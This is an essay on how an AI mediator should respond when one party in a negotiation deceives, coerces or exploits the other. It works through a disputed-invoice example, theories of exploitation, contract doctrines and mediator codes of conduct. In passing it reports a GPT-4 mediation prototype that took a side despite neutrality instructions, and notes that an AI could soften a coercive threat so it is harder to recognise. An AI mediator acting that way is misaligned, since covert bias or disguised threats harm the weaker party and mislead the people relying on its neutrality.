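# How an AI mediator should act when one negotiating party is being exploited

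## What a mediator does, and what counts as exploitation

A mediator is a third party who helps opponents in a dispute reach their own agreement but has no power to impose one. Landlords and tenants, divorcing couples, businesses and governments all use mediation. It is usually cheaper and faster than a lawsuit, and the talks stay private. AI systems now do some of a mediator's work. They carry messages between the parties, summarize what each side wants and draft terms. Other AI systems bargain on behalf of one side.

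The job becomes harder when one party deceives the other, threatens it, or pressures it by taking advantage of its needs. There are four broad views of what an AI mediator should do then. The first is that it should stay neutral whatever the terms. The second is that it should protect the process by stopping lies and threats, but leave the outcome to the parties. The third is that it should help the weaker party, and the fourth is that its duty depends on whom it serves. Choosing among these views requires some idea of what exploitation is, which philosophers disagree about.

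### How a mediation runs

A mediation starts when the parties agree to it, a contract requires it, or a court refers them to it. The mediator first explains the ground rules: the talks are confidential, the parties settle only if they want to, and the mediator will not decide the dispute. After each side tells its story, the mediator lists the issues, tries to find out what each side needs as well as what it demands, and works through the options with them. Many mediators also meet each party alone in a private session (a caucus), where people admit things they would not say in front of an opponent. The mediator keeps those confidences unless the party releases them, carries offers back and forth, and tests each side's optimism by asking what would happen in court. If the parties agree, they write down and sign the terms, which bind them like any other contract.

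A facilitative mediator runs the conversation and gives no opinion on the merits. An evaluative mediator will say how strong each case looks and what a reasonable settlement might be, if the parties want that.

An arbitrator, by contrast, hears both sides and issues a decision that binds them. An advocate, such as a lawyer, argues for one side. A negotiation assistant is an AI that advises one party or bargains for it, so its role is much closer to an advocate's than a mediator's. The party it acts for is its principal, and the other side is the counterparty. What it owes to each is a separate question. Each of these AI systems also has an operator, the business that deploys the model in a product and sets its instructions. The operator of an AI mediator may have no interest in the dispute, or it may be one of the parties, as when a company puts a dispute-resolution chatbot on its own website.

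Codes of conduct commonly ask mediators to be impartial and neutral. Impartiality means treating the parties without favour or prejudice, while neutrality means having no stake in the terms of the agreement and not pushing the parties towards any particular terms. A mediator who pressed every pair of opponents to split the difference would be impartial, since the rule favours nobody, but not neutral.

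### An unpaid invoice

Suppose a freelancer claims 6,000 from a company that disputes the bill. Both sides think she has a 70% chance of winning in court. Going to court would cost her 700 and the company 1,000, whoever wins.

A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no agreement. Negotiators often call this its BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Here both sides' fallback is the lawsuit. On average the court would award her 70% of 6,000, which is 4,200, and she would keep 3,500 after costs. The company would on average pay the 4,200 plus 1,000 in costs of its own, or 5,200. A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept rather than take its fallback. If both sides care only about the average result, her reservation value is 3,500 and the company's is 5,200.

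Any sum between those two figures leaves both sides better off than a trial. This range is the bargaining zone. Its width, 1,700, is the surplus, or total gain from agreeing, and equals the legal costs that a settlement saves. The midpoint, 4,350, gives each side 850 of the surplus.

The midpoint is not necessarily the right answer. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers would choose the terms that maximise the product of their gains. For a settlement of x that product is (x − 3,500) × (5,200 − x), which peaks at the midpoint, 4,350, as long as each extra unit of money is worth the same to a party as the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, last revised in 2022) applies the same method to the sale of a phone. If the seller has been robbed, needs money at once and can find only one buyer, her reservation price drops, and Nash's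 solution drops with it. The formula takes the parties' fallbacks as given, regardless of how they came about.

The freelancer's dispute can go wrong in a similar way, as three variants will show. In the baseline case, nothing is amiss. The company offers 3,600 and refuses to move, so she gains 100 over her fallback and the company gains 1,600.

In the hardship variant, she needs cash this week. A judgment months away is now worth much less to her, so her reservation value falls to 1,500, and the company offers 1,800. The bargaining zone widens to 1,500–5,200 and the surplus grows to 3,700, of which she would get 300. Even an equal split would bring her only 3,350, which is 1,000 less than before, although her legal claim is just as strong. This is a power asymmetry, meaning a difference in fallbacks, information, skill or urgency that lets one side hold out longer.

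In the deception variant, the company falsely tells her that her contract bars a claim. She now puts her chance of winning at 10%, so going to court seems to be worth 600 minus 700, or minus 100. Since she could drop the matter for nothing, any payment looks like a gain, and she would accept 500. But her real fallback is still worth 3,500. If she signs for 500, she ends up 3,000 worse off than if she had sued, and the company ends up 4,700 better off. The company's gain consists of the whole surplus of 1,700 and another 3,000 that she would have had without an agreement.

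In the coercion variant, the company threatens to report her to the immigration authorities unless she settles on its terms. If a report would do her harm worth L, refusing leaves her with 3,500 minus L. For someone who could lose a home and a livelihood, L may easily exceed the whole claim, in which case she would accept a settlement that pays her nothing.

| Case | Value of refusing, as she sees it | Settlement | Her gain over her real fallback | Company's gain over its fallback |
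|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargain | 3,500 | 3,600 | 100 | 1,600 |
| Hardship | 1,500 | 1,800 | 300 | 3,400 |
| Deception | −100 | 500 | −3,000 | 4,700 |
| Coercion | 3,500 − L | As low as 0 | As low as −3,500, had there been no threat | Up to 5,200 |

### Hard bargaining, deception and coercion

The offer of 3,600 is hard bargaining. The company is pressing for most of the surplus, but its only leverage is that it can refuse to settle. She knows her chances of winning and can sue. Some bluffing also counts as hard bargaining. Negotiators routinely claim they can afford less than they can, and the other side expects this and discounts it.

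Deception is intentionally bringing someone to believe something false. Alan Wertheimer, an influential philosopher of exploitation, gives an example in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*. A seller winds a car's odometer back from 90,000 miles to 50,000, and a buyer agrees to pay 10,000 dollars. The buyer has said yes but has not validly consented, because consent has to be informed. In a negotiation, informed consent is agreement given freely by someone who understands the terms and the alternatives. The company's lie invalidates her consent because it misleads her about her chances in court, which is her alternative to agreeing. A bluff about the company's own limit would not have changed her view of those chances.

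Under Wertheimer's test, a proposal is coercive if it would make the other party worse off than some baseline for refusing. A man who threatens to bomb a shop unless the shopkeeper pays him 100 dollars a week is coercing the shopkeeper, but he would not be if he offered to clean the shop every night for the same amount. In the invoice dispute, "settle or we will see you in court" is not coercive, because refusing to settle would lead to court anyway. The threat to report her is coercive, because being reported would leave her worse off than if the company had merely refused to pay.

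*Exploitation's grounding problem* (Ferguson, 2024) follows the philosopher Robert Nozick in using a narrower definition, which requires the threatened act itself to be morally impermissible. This slightly complicates the immigration case, since reporting someone may be lawful. But the company is offering to keep quiet in return for money. Whatever one thinks of reporting itself, threatening it to defeat a wage claim is hard to defend.

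Ferguson's definition also complicates the hardship variant, because under it the variant is free of coercion only if the company honestly disputes the bill. Ferguson argues that a rescuer who charges a drowning person an extortionate sum is coercing them, on the plausible assumption that the rescuer had a duty to help anyway. Similarly, if the company knows it owes the 6,000, it has a duty to pay, and "take 1,800 or wait for the court" is a threat to keep breaching that duty. The discussion below assumes that the company honestly disputes the bill.

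### Exploitation that both sides agree to

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, whether or not they consent or gain. The exploiter must gain, which distinguishes exploitation from mere abuse. The deception and coercion variants are easy cases under this definition, because she loses, she has not validly consented, and hardly anyone would defend the company.

Wertheimer focuses on the harder cases, where the weaker party consents and benefits. In the standard example, a shop raises the price of snow shovels from 15 dollars to 30 when a blizzard increases demand. A customer who pays 30 values the shovel at more than that, so both sides gain. If the shop exploits the customer, it does so through the price. Within the range of prices both would accept, each extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. Wertheimer claims that the customer may have a complaint because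 she is worse off than she would be at a fair price, even though she is better off than with no shovel. Similarly, the freelancer who accepts the hardship settlement of 1,800 gets 300 more than her reservation value but may still have received too little.

Whether a deal is exploitative then depends on what price is fair. One party's need does not by itself make a price unfair. A surgeon who performs a life-saving operation for a reasonable fee exploits nobody, although the patient could hardly refuse. Equal division of the gains does not work as a general test either. In an example from the current encyclopedia entry, a hiker lost in the desert pays 1,000 dollars for a bottle of water. If the hiker values staying alive at a million dollars, nearly all the surplus goes to the hiker, and an equal-split rule would make the water seller the victim. The same doubt applies to the freelancer's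 case. The company gets more than nine tenths of the surplus in money, but 1,800 that stops an eviction might be worth far more to her than 3,400 is to the company.

Wertheimer's own proposal is to ask what the parties would have received in a hypothetical competitive market with good information. He calls this promising but not free of problems. One freelancer's disputed invoice has no going rate, but we can still apply the test by imagining several buyers with ready cash competing to take over her claim. Each could expect about 3,500 from going to court, and more from settling with the company. Competition would push their bids up towards that level, less a charge for the delay and the risk. Unless that charge were enormous, the bids would be well above 1,800, and on Wertheimer's account the company is exploiting her.

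The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to this benchmark. Unequal information is sometimes fair, since people spend time and money acquiring what they know and may charge for it. Pressure can be fair too. Someone who forgot to bring lunch will pay more for a sandwich, but nobody has wronged them. The strength and source of the pressure seem to matter. A freelancer who is short of cash because the company she is negotiating with has not paid her seems worse treated than one who gambled away her savings, but a market price that excludes all pressure would be the same for both.

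Wertheimer also distinguishes how wrong exploitation is (its moral weight) from what anyone should do about it (its moral force). This distinction matters for a mediator, who is a third party that might step in. According to the non-worseness claim, a deal that both sides want and that harms no outsider cannot be worse than no deal if the stronger party was free to walk away. Most writers on exploitation doubt this claim. It also applies poorly to the invoice dispute, since a company that may owe money is not obviously free to walk away. The practical worry behind the claim is harder to dismiss, because if someone blocks the settlement at 1,800 and nothing replaces it, the freelancer is left waiting for a court date without money for rent.

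Wertheimer offers two replies. First, a person may know that a bad deal is better than no deal but not that a better deal is available, so interfering can serve that person's own aims. Second, when the exploiter is the only possible partner, ruling out the extortionate price may lead to a reasonable one. The company gains from any settlement below 5,200, so if a settlement at 1,800 were ruled out, it would have good reason to offer more. The second reply is weaker if the company can wait and knows that she cannot.

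### Exploitation as domination

A rival account defines exploitation without reference to fairness. According to *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (Vrousalis, 2013), one party exploits another when, within a systematic relationship between them, it uses the other's vulnerability to extract a net benefit. A person is vulnerable in this sense when they need something that they can get from only one source, and that source is free to withhold it. Vrousalis holds that enriching oneself in this way, at least in economic life, is a form of domination, a use of power that treats the other person with disrespect. The later book *Exploitation as Domination* calls this "a dividend of servitude".

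Vrousalis's argument relies on an example in which one person finds another in a pit and could easily pull them out, but first demands a million euros or a signature on a sweatshop contract. Vrousalis takes this to be exploitation if anything is. It would still be exploitation if the person in the pit had got there through their own free choices, from a fair starting point, after declining cheap insurance. Exploitation therefore does not require an unjust background, and Vrousalis argues that it does not require coercion either.

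Vrousalis's account reaches the same verdict as Wertheimer's on the hardship variant, but for a different reason. The freelancer needs cash, only the company can pay her this week, and the company uses that to keep the fruits of her work for less. One could object that a single invoice is not a "systematic relationship". The two accounts can disagree when the price is better for her. Suppose the company would have paid her 4,350 but cuts its offer to 3,600 after learning that she is desperate. A freelancer in no hurry might also have accepted 3,600, so Wertheimer may find nothing unfair in the price. Vrousalis can still object that the company profited from her need. A mediator using Wertheimer's account would need to estimate what the claim would fetch without the pressure, while one using Vrousalis's would need to know why the offer is low.

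The main objection to the domination account is that it counts too much as exploitation. The philosopher Richard Arneson points out that people make use of each other's weaknesses all the time without doing anything wrong. A sandwich seller profits from a customer's hunger, and nobody minds if the price is ordinary. It is difficult to distinguish this sale from the pit case without appealing to unfair terms again. Valdman (2009), in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, combines parts of both views and argues that the wrong lies in extracting excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse.

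Ferguson objects to fairness accounts from the opposite direction. People may give their work away or sell it at a fair price, so it would be odd if they lacked the power to sell it for something in between. On this view, if the freelancer validly consents to 1,800, she waives her complaint about the terms, and the company no longer wrongs her. For Ferguson, the serious wrongs are those that invalidate consent: fraud, coercion, and pressure that stops a person from thinking clearly. Poverty is not among them, since people with few options often weigh those options with great care. Ferguson expressly leaves aside whether outsiders may interfere with such a deal, so the argument does not directly settle what a mediator should do. It does suggest that a mediator should examine how the freelancer came to agree before examining the price.

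### What contract law undoes

English and American courts draw their lines in roughly the place that Ferguson's argument would predict. Four doctrines let a party escape a contract that it has signed:

- Misrepresentation covers false statements that induced the agreement, and in many cases even innocent ones.
- Duress covers illegitimate threats that left no reasonable alternative.
- Undue influence covers the abuse of trust or personal ascendancy, as when a carer talks a dependent patient into a sale.
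- Unconscionability covers grossly one-sided terms that a party accepted without a meaningful choice. American courts apply it more readily than English ones, and neither use it often between businesses.

In most of these cases the contract is voidable, meaning that it stands until the victim acts to set it aside. The freelancer who signed for 500 therefore has to discover the lie and then prove it, and proving it may be difficult if the company lied in a confidential mediation. Courts have also historically been slower to give relief for false statements about the law than about facts. The immigration threat is a strong candidate for duress, but someone who fears the authorities is unlikely to bring a case.

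The hardship settlement would probably survive a legal challenge. The closest precedent in her favor is an English case, *D & C Builders v Rees* (1966). A small building firm was owed about 480 pounds and was close to ruin. The customer's wife knew this and offered 300 pounds or nothing. The builders took the money and then sued for the rest, and the Court of Appeal ruled for them. But the court treated the full debt as due, whereas the company honestly disputes the freelancer's bill. People ordinarily settle by giving up a doubtful claim for a certain sum.

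## The case for staying neutral

The best-known defence of neutrality began as an argument about environmental disputes. In 1981 Lawrence Susskind, a professor of urban planning, proposed that mediators in such disputes should answer for the fairness of the result. The legal scholar and mediator Joseph Stulberg replied that this was "conceptually and pragmatically incompatible with the goals and purposes of mediation". Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, accepts that someone with power and a preferred outcome can settle a dispute, as parents and police officers often do. But the parties cannot know whether such a person will keep confidences or order the agenda to favour one result. Stulberg argues that a commitment to neutrality settles these questions in advance, and that this is why people let a mediator into their dispute.

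Stulberg's neutral mediator takes an active part in the bargaining. In one example, a union wants five more days of vacation for everyone, while the employer wants longer working hours. The mediator tells the union privately that most of its members already have 33 days off a year, and that the employer will hardly move on this point. The union might do better to ask for the day after Thanksgiving off and make up the time later. The mediator then points out to the employer that it would lose no working hours under this swap. Both remarks are forecasts of what the other side will accept, and neither implies that anyone is right. Stulberg adds that a mediator should be guided by "what is attainable", and should not call one side's proposal fair or scold a party for bargaining in bad faith.

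Stulberg accepts that the terms a party can get depend on who can hold out longer. If a party keeps insisting on terms that the other side will refuse, the mediator should make that party reconsider how much power it has. A mediator who tells the freelancer that the company will not go above 3,600 helps the company use its advantage, even though the mediator did not create it.

Stulberg also considers plainly wrong terms, such as a racially discriminatory hiring policy that an employer and a union have agreed on. The mediator should ask the parties whether the policy is legal, whether they would want everyone to act on the same principle, and whether it serves their own long-term interests. If they persist, the mediator may withdraw, but as a matter of personal conscience and not as part of the job.

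### Neutral or merely impartial

Three decades later, *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* (Stulberg, 2012) explained why a mediator must be neutral as well as impartial. In its example, a tenant withholds two months' rent because the landlord painted her walls white instead of the promised dark blue, which is no defence in most of the United States. A mediator who tells her to pay is impartial, because they would say the same to any tenant, but they are not neutral, because they are pushing her towards the result a court would reach. Without that pressure, the parties might agree that she can paint the walls blue if she later pays to have them repainted, and the landlord might waive the unpaid rent.

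Neutrality helps this tenant because the law is against her. Stulberg also considers the reverse case, in which the apartment has no heat or hot water and the law is on the tenant's side. A neutral mediator will not press that landlord to follow the law either. The freelancer is closer to this second tenant, since she would probably win in court. *Neutrality in 2020*, a more recent reply to Stulberg, calls the 1981 article "foundational" but questions whether mediators today understand neutrality as Stulberg meant it.

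Robert Baruch Bush and Joseph Folger reach a similar position from a different theory of what mediation is for. Their book *The Promise of Mediation* (1994) introduced transformative mediation, which the US Postal Service later adopted for workplace discrimination complaints. They think that conflict leaves people self-absorbed and feeling weak, and that mediation succeeds if the parties regain confidence in their ability to decide (empowerment) and begin to see each other's point of view (recognition), whether or not they settle. In a 1996 article they summed up the mediator's attitude to the parties' choices as "the parties know best". A transformative mediator would hesitate even to test a party's optimism unless invited to.

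On this theory, a mediator who rescues the freelancer from a poor offer confirms her sense that she cannot look after herself. That worry is reasonable when two colleagues must keep working together, but it matters less in a dispute over one invoice, where she may care mainly about the money. Bush and Folger also say that empowerment includes understanding one's options clearly, so a company that has lied to her about those options cannot rely on their theory.

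### What the Model Standards require

The leading American code is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), issued by the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution. Standard I requires mediators to respect self-determination, which it defines as a "voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices". Under the standard, a mediator cannot personally ensure that a choice is free and informed, but should, where appropriate, tell the parties why it is important to consult other professionals. It also forbids mediators to undermine self-determination to raise settlement rates or fees.

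Standard II requires mediators to be impartial, avoid even the appearance of partiality, and withdraw if they cannot remain impartial. Helping a weaker party can conflict with these duties. Mediation Magazine's *Mediation Standards of Conduct* gives the example of a mediator who protects the less powerful side, no longer appears impartial, and so may break the code without acting immorally.

However, neither standard requires mediators to be neutral about the terms of an agreement, an omission Stulberg regrets. A mediator who tells every tenant to pay does not obviously breach Standard II. Anyone arguing for neutrality therefore has to rely on Standard I, which protects only informed and uncoerced choices.

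The 2005 text was still current in June 2026, when Mediation Magazine reported that a joint committee of the sponsoring organizations was reviewing it. AFCC's *2025 Revision of the Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) revises a separate code. Some states also have their own versions, and the State Bar of Michigan's *Proposed Revisions to Michigan Mediator Standards of Conduct I and II* (2026) would amend Michigan's on the same two subjects.

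### The argument step by step

The first premise is that the parties know their own interests better than the mediator does. An outsider can calculate that 4,350 splits the surplus equally, but cannot easily tell what a quick end to the dispute is worth to the freelancer. Stulberg makes this point against Susskind, who wants mediators to secure the greatest joint gains. To do so, a mediator would need to know everyone's preferences and consider every possible solution. The premise is strong when a party understands her alternatives and weak in the deception variant, where the freelancer knows what she wants but is wrong about what she can get.

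The next premise is that a mediator needs the trust of both sides. If each side privately tells the mediator the worst terms it would accept, the mediator knows whether a deal is possible. But a company that expects the mediator to push for a fair price has good reason to hide its limit. Stulberg says the parties will then "calculate what information they will share", as they do with an opponent, and some disputes that could have settled will go to court.

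One could reply that the mediator can announce at the start that it will not help with unfair terms, and let the parties decide whether to go ahead. Stulberg does not object to anyone offering such a service, but thinks calling it mediation is misleading. Stulberg's objection to the name is less persuasive for an AI product, which can be called anything, but the argument about confidences still applies to it.

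The third premise is that a mediator who judges fairness decides the case without a judge's safeguards. Stulberg warns that mediators who enforce their own view of a good outcome become "philosopher-kings". A judge hears each side answer the other's evidence, gives reasons in public and can be overruled on appeal. A mediator may have heard the decisive fact in a private session, where the other party could not dispute it. In the invoice dispute, whether 1,800 is too little depends partly on the quality of the work, which nobody has decided.

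All this explains why mediators should not impose terms, but does not show that the terms the parties choose will be just. For that, Stulberg borrows the idea of pure procedural justice from the philosopher John Rawls. When people make fair bets, there is no independent standard for who should end up with the money, and whatever distribution results is fair. Stulberg claims that mediation works in the same way if it meets six conditions:

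- Each party is able to make its own decisions.
- Nobody permanently gives up a fundamental freedom.
- The terms could in principle be made public.
- The people affected can take part and raise what matters to them.
- The parties have some way to get adequate information.
- People with deeply different values can take part without giving them up.

The neutralist and the theorist of exploitation disagree about the hardship variant, which can meet all six conditions and still end at 1,800 because the freelancer's need for cash arose outside the mediation. Stulberg says in a footnote that a power difference that lets one party refuse to discuss what the other wants to discuss is an important challenge, "but not a justice one". Anyone who accepts Wertheimer's market test will disagree, since on that test a careful procedure does not make 1,800 a fair price. Rawls's comparison also assumes that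 the bettors start from a fair position.

### What changes when the mediator is an AI

A human mediator who tends to favour companies affects only their own disputes, and other mediators have different biases. One AI model could handle 100,000 invoice disputes. If it moved each settlement by 50 towards the company, freelancers would lose 5 million in total. Probably none of them would notice, because 50 is small compared with a bargaining zone of 1,700. This is a good reason to keep a model from promoting its own idea of a fair price. It is a weaker reason to trust a model that has only been told to be neutral, since its summaries and questions can still favour one side. One advantage of a uniform bias over the scattered biases of human mediators is that someone with access to all the settlements can measure and correct it.

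An early prototype shows how a model can take sides even when told to remain neutral. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to draft messages for a human mediator and, experimentally, to mediate by itself. In a made-up dispute over a camera that broke in the post, the seller asked why he should be liable when the postal service was at fault. The human mediator then told the model to ask about the camera's model, value and condition. Its draft did so, but first told the seller that "part of the responsibility lies in the packaging". Westermann and colleagues acknowledged that this could be seen as taking a side. This single example from a long-outdated model doesn't show how often current systems do this. But the slip is easy to miss, because the sentence sounds like a helpful remark leading into a question.

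The prototype's designers noted that parties would be free to disregard an AI mediator. Stulberg had already rejected this excuse for human mediators who push their own solutions, because it "defends almost any conduct". People also rely more on a neutral's word than on an opponent's. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* argues that parties expect an "unvarnished assessment" from a mediator, and that a mediator therefore may not exaggerate as an advocate does. If the freelancer believes that a machine has no reason to favour anyone, a casual remark from the AI mediator that 3,600 is reasonable might end the negotiation.

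She would also find the remark hard to challenge. She can ask the model for its reasons, but cannot easily check whether those reasons led to the remark. If the model relied on something the company said in confidence, it may not be able to tell her. She cannot appeal unless the operator provides for human review.

It is less clear that the public expects an AI to be neutral. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed 488 people in Germany in June 2025 about a dispute between a landlord and a tenant. Respondents mentioned saving time and money as benefits more often than neutral decisions. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that AI recommendations are trustworthy, fair and unbiased was 2.92, just below the midpoint. Some praised AI as incorruptible, while others worried that people would trust it too much or that it would adopt the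 opinion of whoever was typing. That last worry matters for private sessions, in which a model hears one side at a time.

The survey is only indirect evidence about mediators, because it used "mediation" to mean an AI that replaced a human judge and proposed a solution. Respondents who wanted this AI to be neutral may have meant that its ruling should be unbiased, but a mediator who leaves the terms to the parties makes no ruling.

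### Whoever tells the first story

Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin argued in *Practice and Paradox* (1991) that neutrality in practice favours whoever tells the first coherent story. They interviewed mediators and analysed community mediation sessions. The first speaker defined what the dispute was about and cast the other party as at fault. The second speaker then spent their time denying the accusations. Mediators could give both sides equal turns and believe they had been even-handed, while the discussion stayed on the first speaker's terms.

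Suppose the company opens by saying that the contract bars the freelancer's claim and that it is offering 500 out of goodwill. If she replies that such a clause would be unfair, the two sides are now discussing a clause that does not exist, whereas they would have been discussing her unpaid work if she had gone first.

The neutralist can reply that this is a repairable fault in the process. A mediator can ask the second speaker to start afresh instead of answering the charges, and ask questions that let both parties appear in a better light. Cobb and Rifkin themselves recommended managing the stories more actively. This fits Stulberg's view that a mediator must be neutral about outcomes "but not neutral with respect to process". An AI mediator could also collect both accounts in writing before either party reads the other's.

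The reply rebuts the charge that neutral mediators must let the first speaker win, but it does not show that a mediator can avoid influencing the terms. The mediator still has to decide which story needs reopening, and that decision can help the freelancer more than any remark about price.

### Self-determination under pressure to settle

*The Thinning Vision of Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* (Nancy Welsh, 2001) raises a different problem. Early advocates of mediation imagined the parties speaking for themselves, choosing the standards that mattered to them and inventing their own solutions. Once courts began sending large numbers of cases to mediation, lawyers did more of the talking, and mediators did more to evaluate cases and press the parties. Self-determination came closer to meaning only the absence of coercion, much as in ordinary contract law. Welsh relies largely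 on court rules and judicial decisions, which are better evidence of how the legal ideal changed than of what the average party experienced.

Some mediators make the same complaint today. In *Thoughts on 2005 Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, the mediator Best (2026) told the committee reviewing the code that some colleagues deliberately stretch a case over a full day so that it settles when everyone is exhausted. Best says practitioners discuss this openly at conferences, but gives no figures.

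A neutralist can agree with nearly all of this. Pressuring parties to settle departs from neutrality, and Standard I already forbids putting settlement rates ahead of the parties' choices. Welsh's proposed remedy, a three-day cooling-off period before a mediated agreement becomes binding, does not change the terms. It would give the deceived freelancer time to show her contract to a lawyer, but in the hardship variant she might not be able to wait three days.

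An AI mediator may not be able to stay neutral if its operator wants settlements, and the operator may well judge it by how many cases it closes. The LLMediator prompt included instructions to be neutral and to guide the parties to an amicable settlement. Those instructions conflict whenever one party would do better to walk away. An AI also never gets tired, so it could outlast both parties more easily than any human mediator.

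### The invoice dispute under strict neutrality

In the baseline case, strict neutrality works well. The mediator passes on the offer of 3,600, asks the freelancer what she expects from a trial, and asks the company what it will do if she refuses. That last question may lead the company to offer more, since a lawsuit would cost it 1,600 more on average than settling at 3,600. But the mediator does not suggest 4,350. If the offer stays at 3,600, the freelancer decides whether a gain of 100 over her average result at trial is worth taking.

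In the hardship variant, the mediator can ask whether she could be paid quickly before the final amount is settled. Perhaps the company would pay 1,800 now and leave the rest for later. If it refuses, the mediator lets her sign. The best argument for neutrality here is practical, since blocking the deal could leave her without the rent, but letting her sign means the company keeps whatever its position allows it to take.

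The deception variant is much harder. Suppose the mediator knows from reading the contract that nothing in it bars her claim. It can ask the company to point to the clause, which is a neutral question and may be enough to expose the lie. It can also advise her to see a lawyer. It should make clear that it is not her adviser, or she may take its silence as confirmation. Bloomberg Law's *ABA Says Third-Party Lawyer-Mediators Must Be ‘Credibly Neutral’* (2025) reports that the American Bar Association now asks lawyers who mediate to explain the difference between mediator and adviser to people without lawyers. If she still believes the company, a strictly neutral mediator either lets her sign for 500 or withdraws.

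If the mediator withdraws without an explanation, she could end up worse off. If she still believes the lie, she may drop the claim and get nothing. If she discovers the truth, she has her fallback of 3,500. Withdrawal is better for her on average than a settlement of 500 that she never questions only if it gives her more than a one-in-seven chance of discovering the truth.

In the coercion variant, a mediator that passes on the company's threat to report her helps the company threaten her. An AI could also make the threat sound polite. LLMediator had a feature that suggested rewording angry messages while keeping their content, and it turned a tenant's "I will see you in court!" into a friendly hope of finding a solution "before considering legal action". This is harmless when the threat is a lawsuit, but a threat to report someone to the immigration authorities would still be a threat after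 such a rewrite, and might be harder to recognize as one.

Withdrawing does not remove this threat either, because the company can repeat it in a private email. But a settlement made under the threat is not an "uncoerced decision", so the mediator has no reason under Standard I to respect it as the freelancer's choice. The same is true of the settlement for 500, which was not an informed decision. Anyone who defends neutrality for the sake of self-determination therefore cannot be indifferent to lies and threats, even if the price is not the mediator's concern.

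## The case for protecting the process but not the outcome

A mediator can refuse to help with lies and threats without having a view about the price. On this middle position, the parties decide the terms, but the mediator must do what it can to ensure that each of them understands the agreement and enters it freely. The mediator writes up the deal if the freelancer accepts 3,600 knowing that she would probably win in court. But if she accepts 500 because she believes in a clause that does not exist, the mediator must address that mistake before going ahead.

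Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. *Informed Consent in Mediation* (Nolan-Haley, 1999) argued that mediation should follow the same principle, particularly for the sake of people without lawyers. Its requirements would vary with where the mediation takes place, how voluntary the parties' consent is, and whether they have lawyers. Two companies whose lawyers picked the mediator need little explanation, but a freelancer who has no lawyer and was steered to a chatbot by the company's website needs much more. She may not know that she can refuse to mediate.

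Explaining things to the party without a lawyer can look like taking that party's side. *Informed Consent in Mediation* (Ware, 2014) highlights an article by the law professor Michael Colatrella on how mediators can help such parties make informed choices while meeting their ethical duties. A partial answer is that the same rule can also help the other party. Suppose the freelancer wrongly believes that a court would double the 6,000 as a penalty for late payment. She would then value going to court at 70% of 12,000, minus 700, or 7,700. The company will pay at most 5,200, so no deal is possible until someone corrects her. A mediator who protects the process would correct this mistake too, which would benefit the company.

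### What Standard VI requires

The *Model Standards* use "shall" for duties and "should" for practices that a mediator may depart from only for very strong reasons. Under Standard VI, which concerns the quality of the process, a mediator "shall not" knowingly misrepresent a material fact but "should" promote honesty among the participants. The rule against the mediator lying is therefore stricter than the rule about addressing other people's lies.

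The code also requires mediators to take appropriate steps if they believe anyone's conduct jeopardizes the mediation's compliance with the code. The mediator chooses the steps, which can include postponing, withdrawing from or ending the mediation if necessary. A serious lie or threat seems to trigger this duty because it prevents the free and informed choice that Standard I protects.

Under Standard VI, if a party has difficulty understanding the issues or the settlement options, the mediator should also look for adjustments that would let that party take part. Such adjustments help a freelancer who cannot follow the contract, but not one who understands it and is short of rent money.

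A Florida rule goes a little further. *How Do You Deal With This* (Marsee, 2019), a set of training slides, cites it as covering termination of a mediation for fraud, duress, a party's inability to bargain, or unconscionability. Because of the last ground, a Florida mediator cannot ignore the outcome entirely, though the hardship settlement would probably not count as unconscionable.

### Screening for abuse

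Family mediators have thought most about consent that only appears free. A spouse who fears violence at home may agree to anything in the other's presence. The American Bar Association's 1984 standards for family mediators did not address domestic violence, one of the gaps a committee found when it reviewed them after 1996, according to a history published by the Supreme Court of Ohio. The later *Model Standards of Practice for Family and Divorce Mediation*, posted on the North Dakota Courts' website, call for mediators to be prepared to identify families with a history of domestic or child abuse. Mediators often do this by interviewing each party alone before any joint meeting.

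Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators and then sketched several AI tools on paper. One tool would interview each party, analyse their words, voices and faces, and alert the mediators to stop if the risk of partner violence passed a threshold. The researchers warn that this tool could side with the abuser, because an abuser may come across as calm and reasonable while a traumatized victim seems incoherent or hostile.

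They also note that existing screening tools have detected as few as 30% of victims. Suppose that one case in five involves abuse and that such a tool never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 cases, it would flag 6 and pass 94, of which 14 would still involve abuse. For a mediator who relied on the tool, the share of cases involving abuse would fall only from 20% to about 15%.

A simpler form of screening would suit the invoice dispute. Before any offers, an AI mediator could ask each party alone whether anyone has said something that would make it hard to refuse a settlement. Asking every party the same question avoids accusing anyone, and it may reveal a threat that the company made by private email. Someone who fears the authorities may still not confide in a chatbot, especially one that runs on the company's website.

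### From a question to a human reviewer

The table lists the mediator's possible responses when something does look wrong, from mildest to strongest, each with a sentence that an AI could use in the invoice dispute.

| Move | What an AI mediator could say |
|---|---|
| Ask a question that tests an assumption | "Which clause of the contract bars the claim?" |
| Slow the pace | "Would you both agree to leave this offer open until Friday?" |
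| Hold a private session | "I'd like to speak with each of you separately before we go on." |
| Give both sides neutral legal information | "A party who relies on a clause normally has to show where it is." |
| Suggest independent advice | "I can't advise either of you, but a lawyer or legal clinic could read the contract before you sign." |
| Ask for a claim to be documented | "Please upload the clause, so that you can both read it." |
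| Decline to draft the terms | "I can't write up an agreement that rests on a clause nobody has produced." |
| Withdraw | "I am ending this mediation. Neither of you has agreed to anything." |
| Alert a human | "I have paused the session and asked a human mediator to look at it." |

There is a practical reason to start near the top. One mediator in the interview study, whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues call Caleb, worked with two groups of students who kept fighting. A junior co-mediator got caught up in the emotion and began telling students they had done wrong. One of the groups withdrew, and the mediation stalled. An open accusation can also make a company withdraw, even one that has made an honest mistake about its contract.

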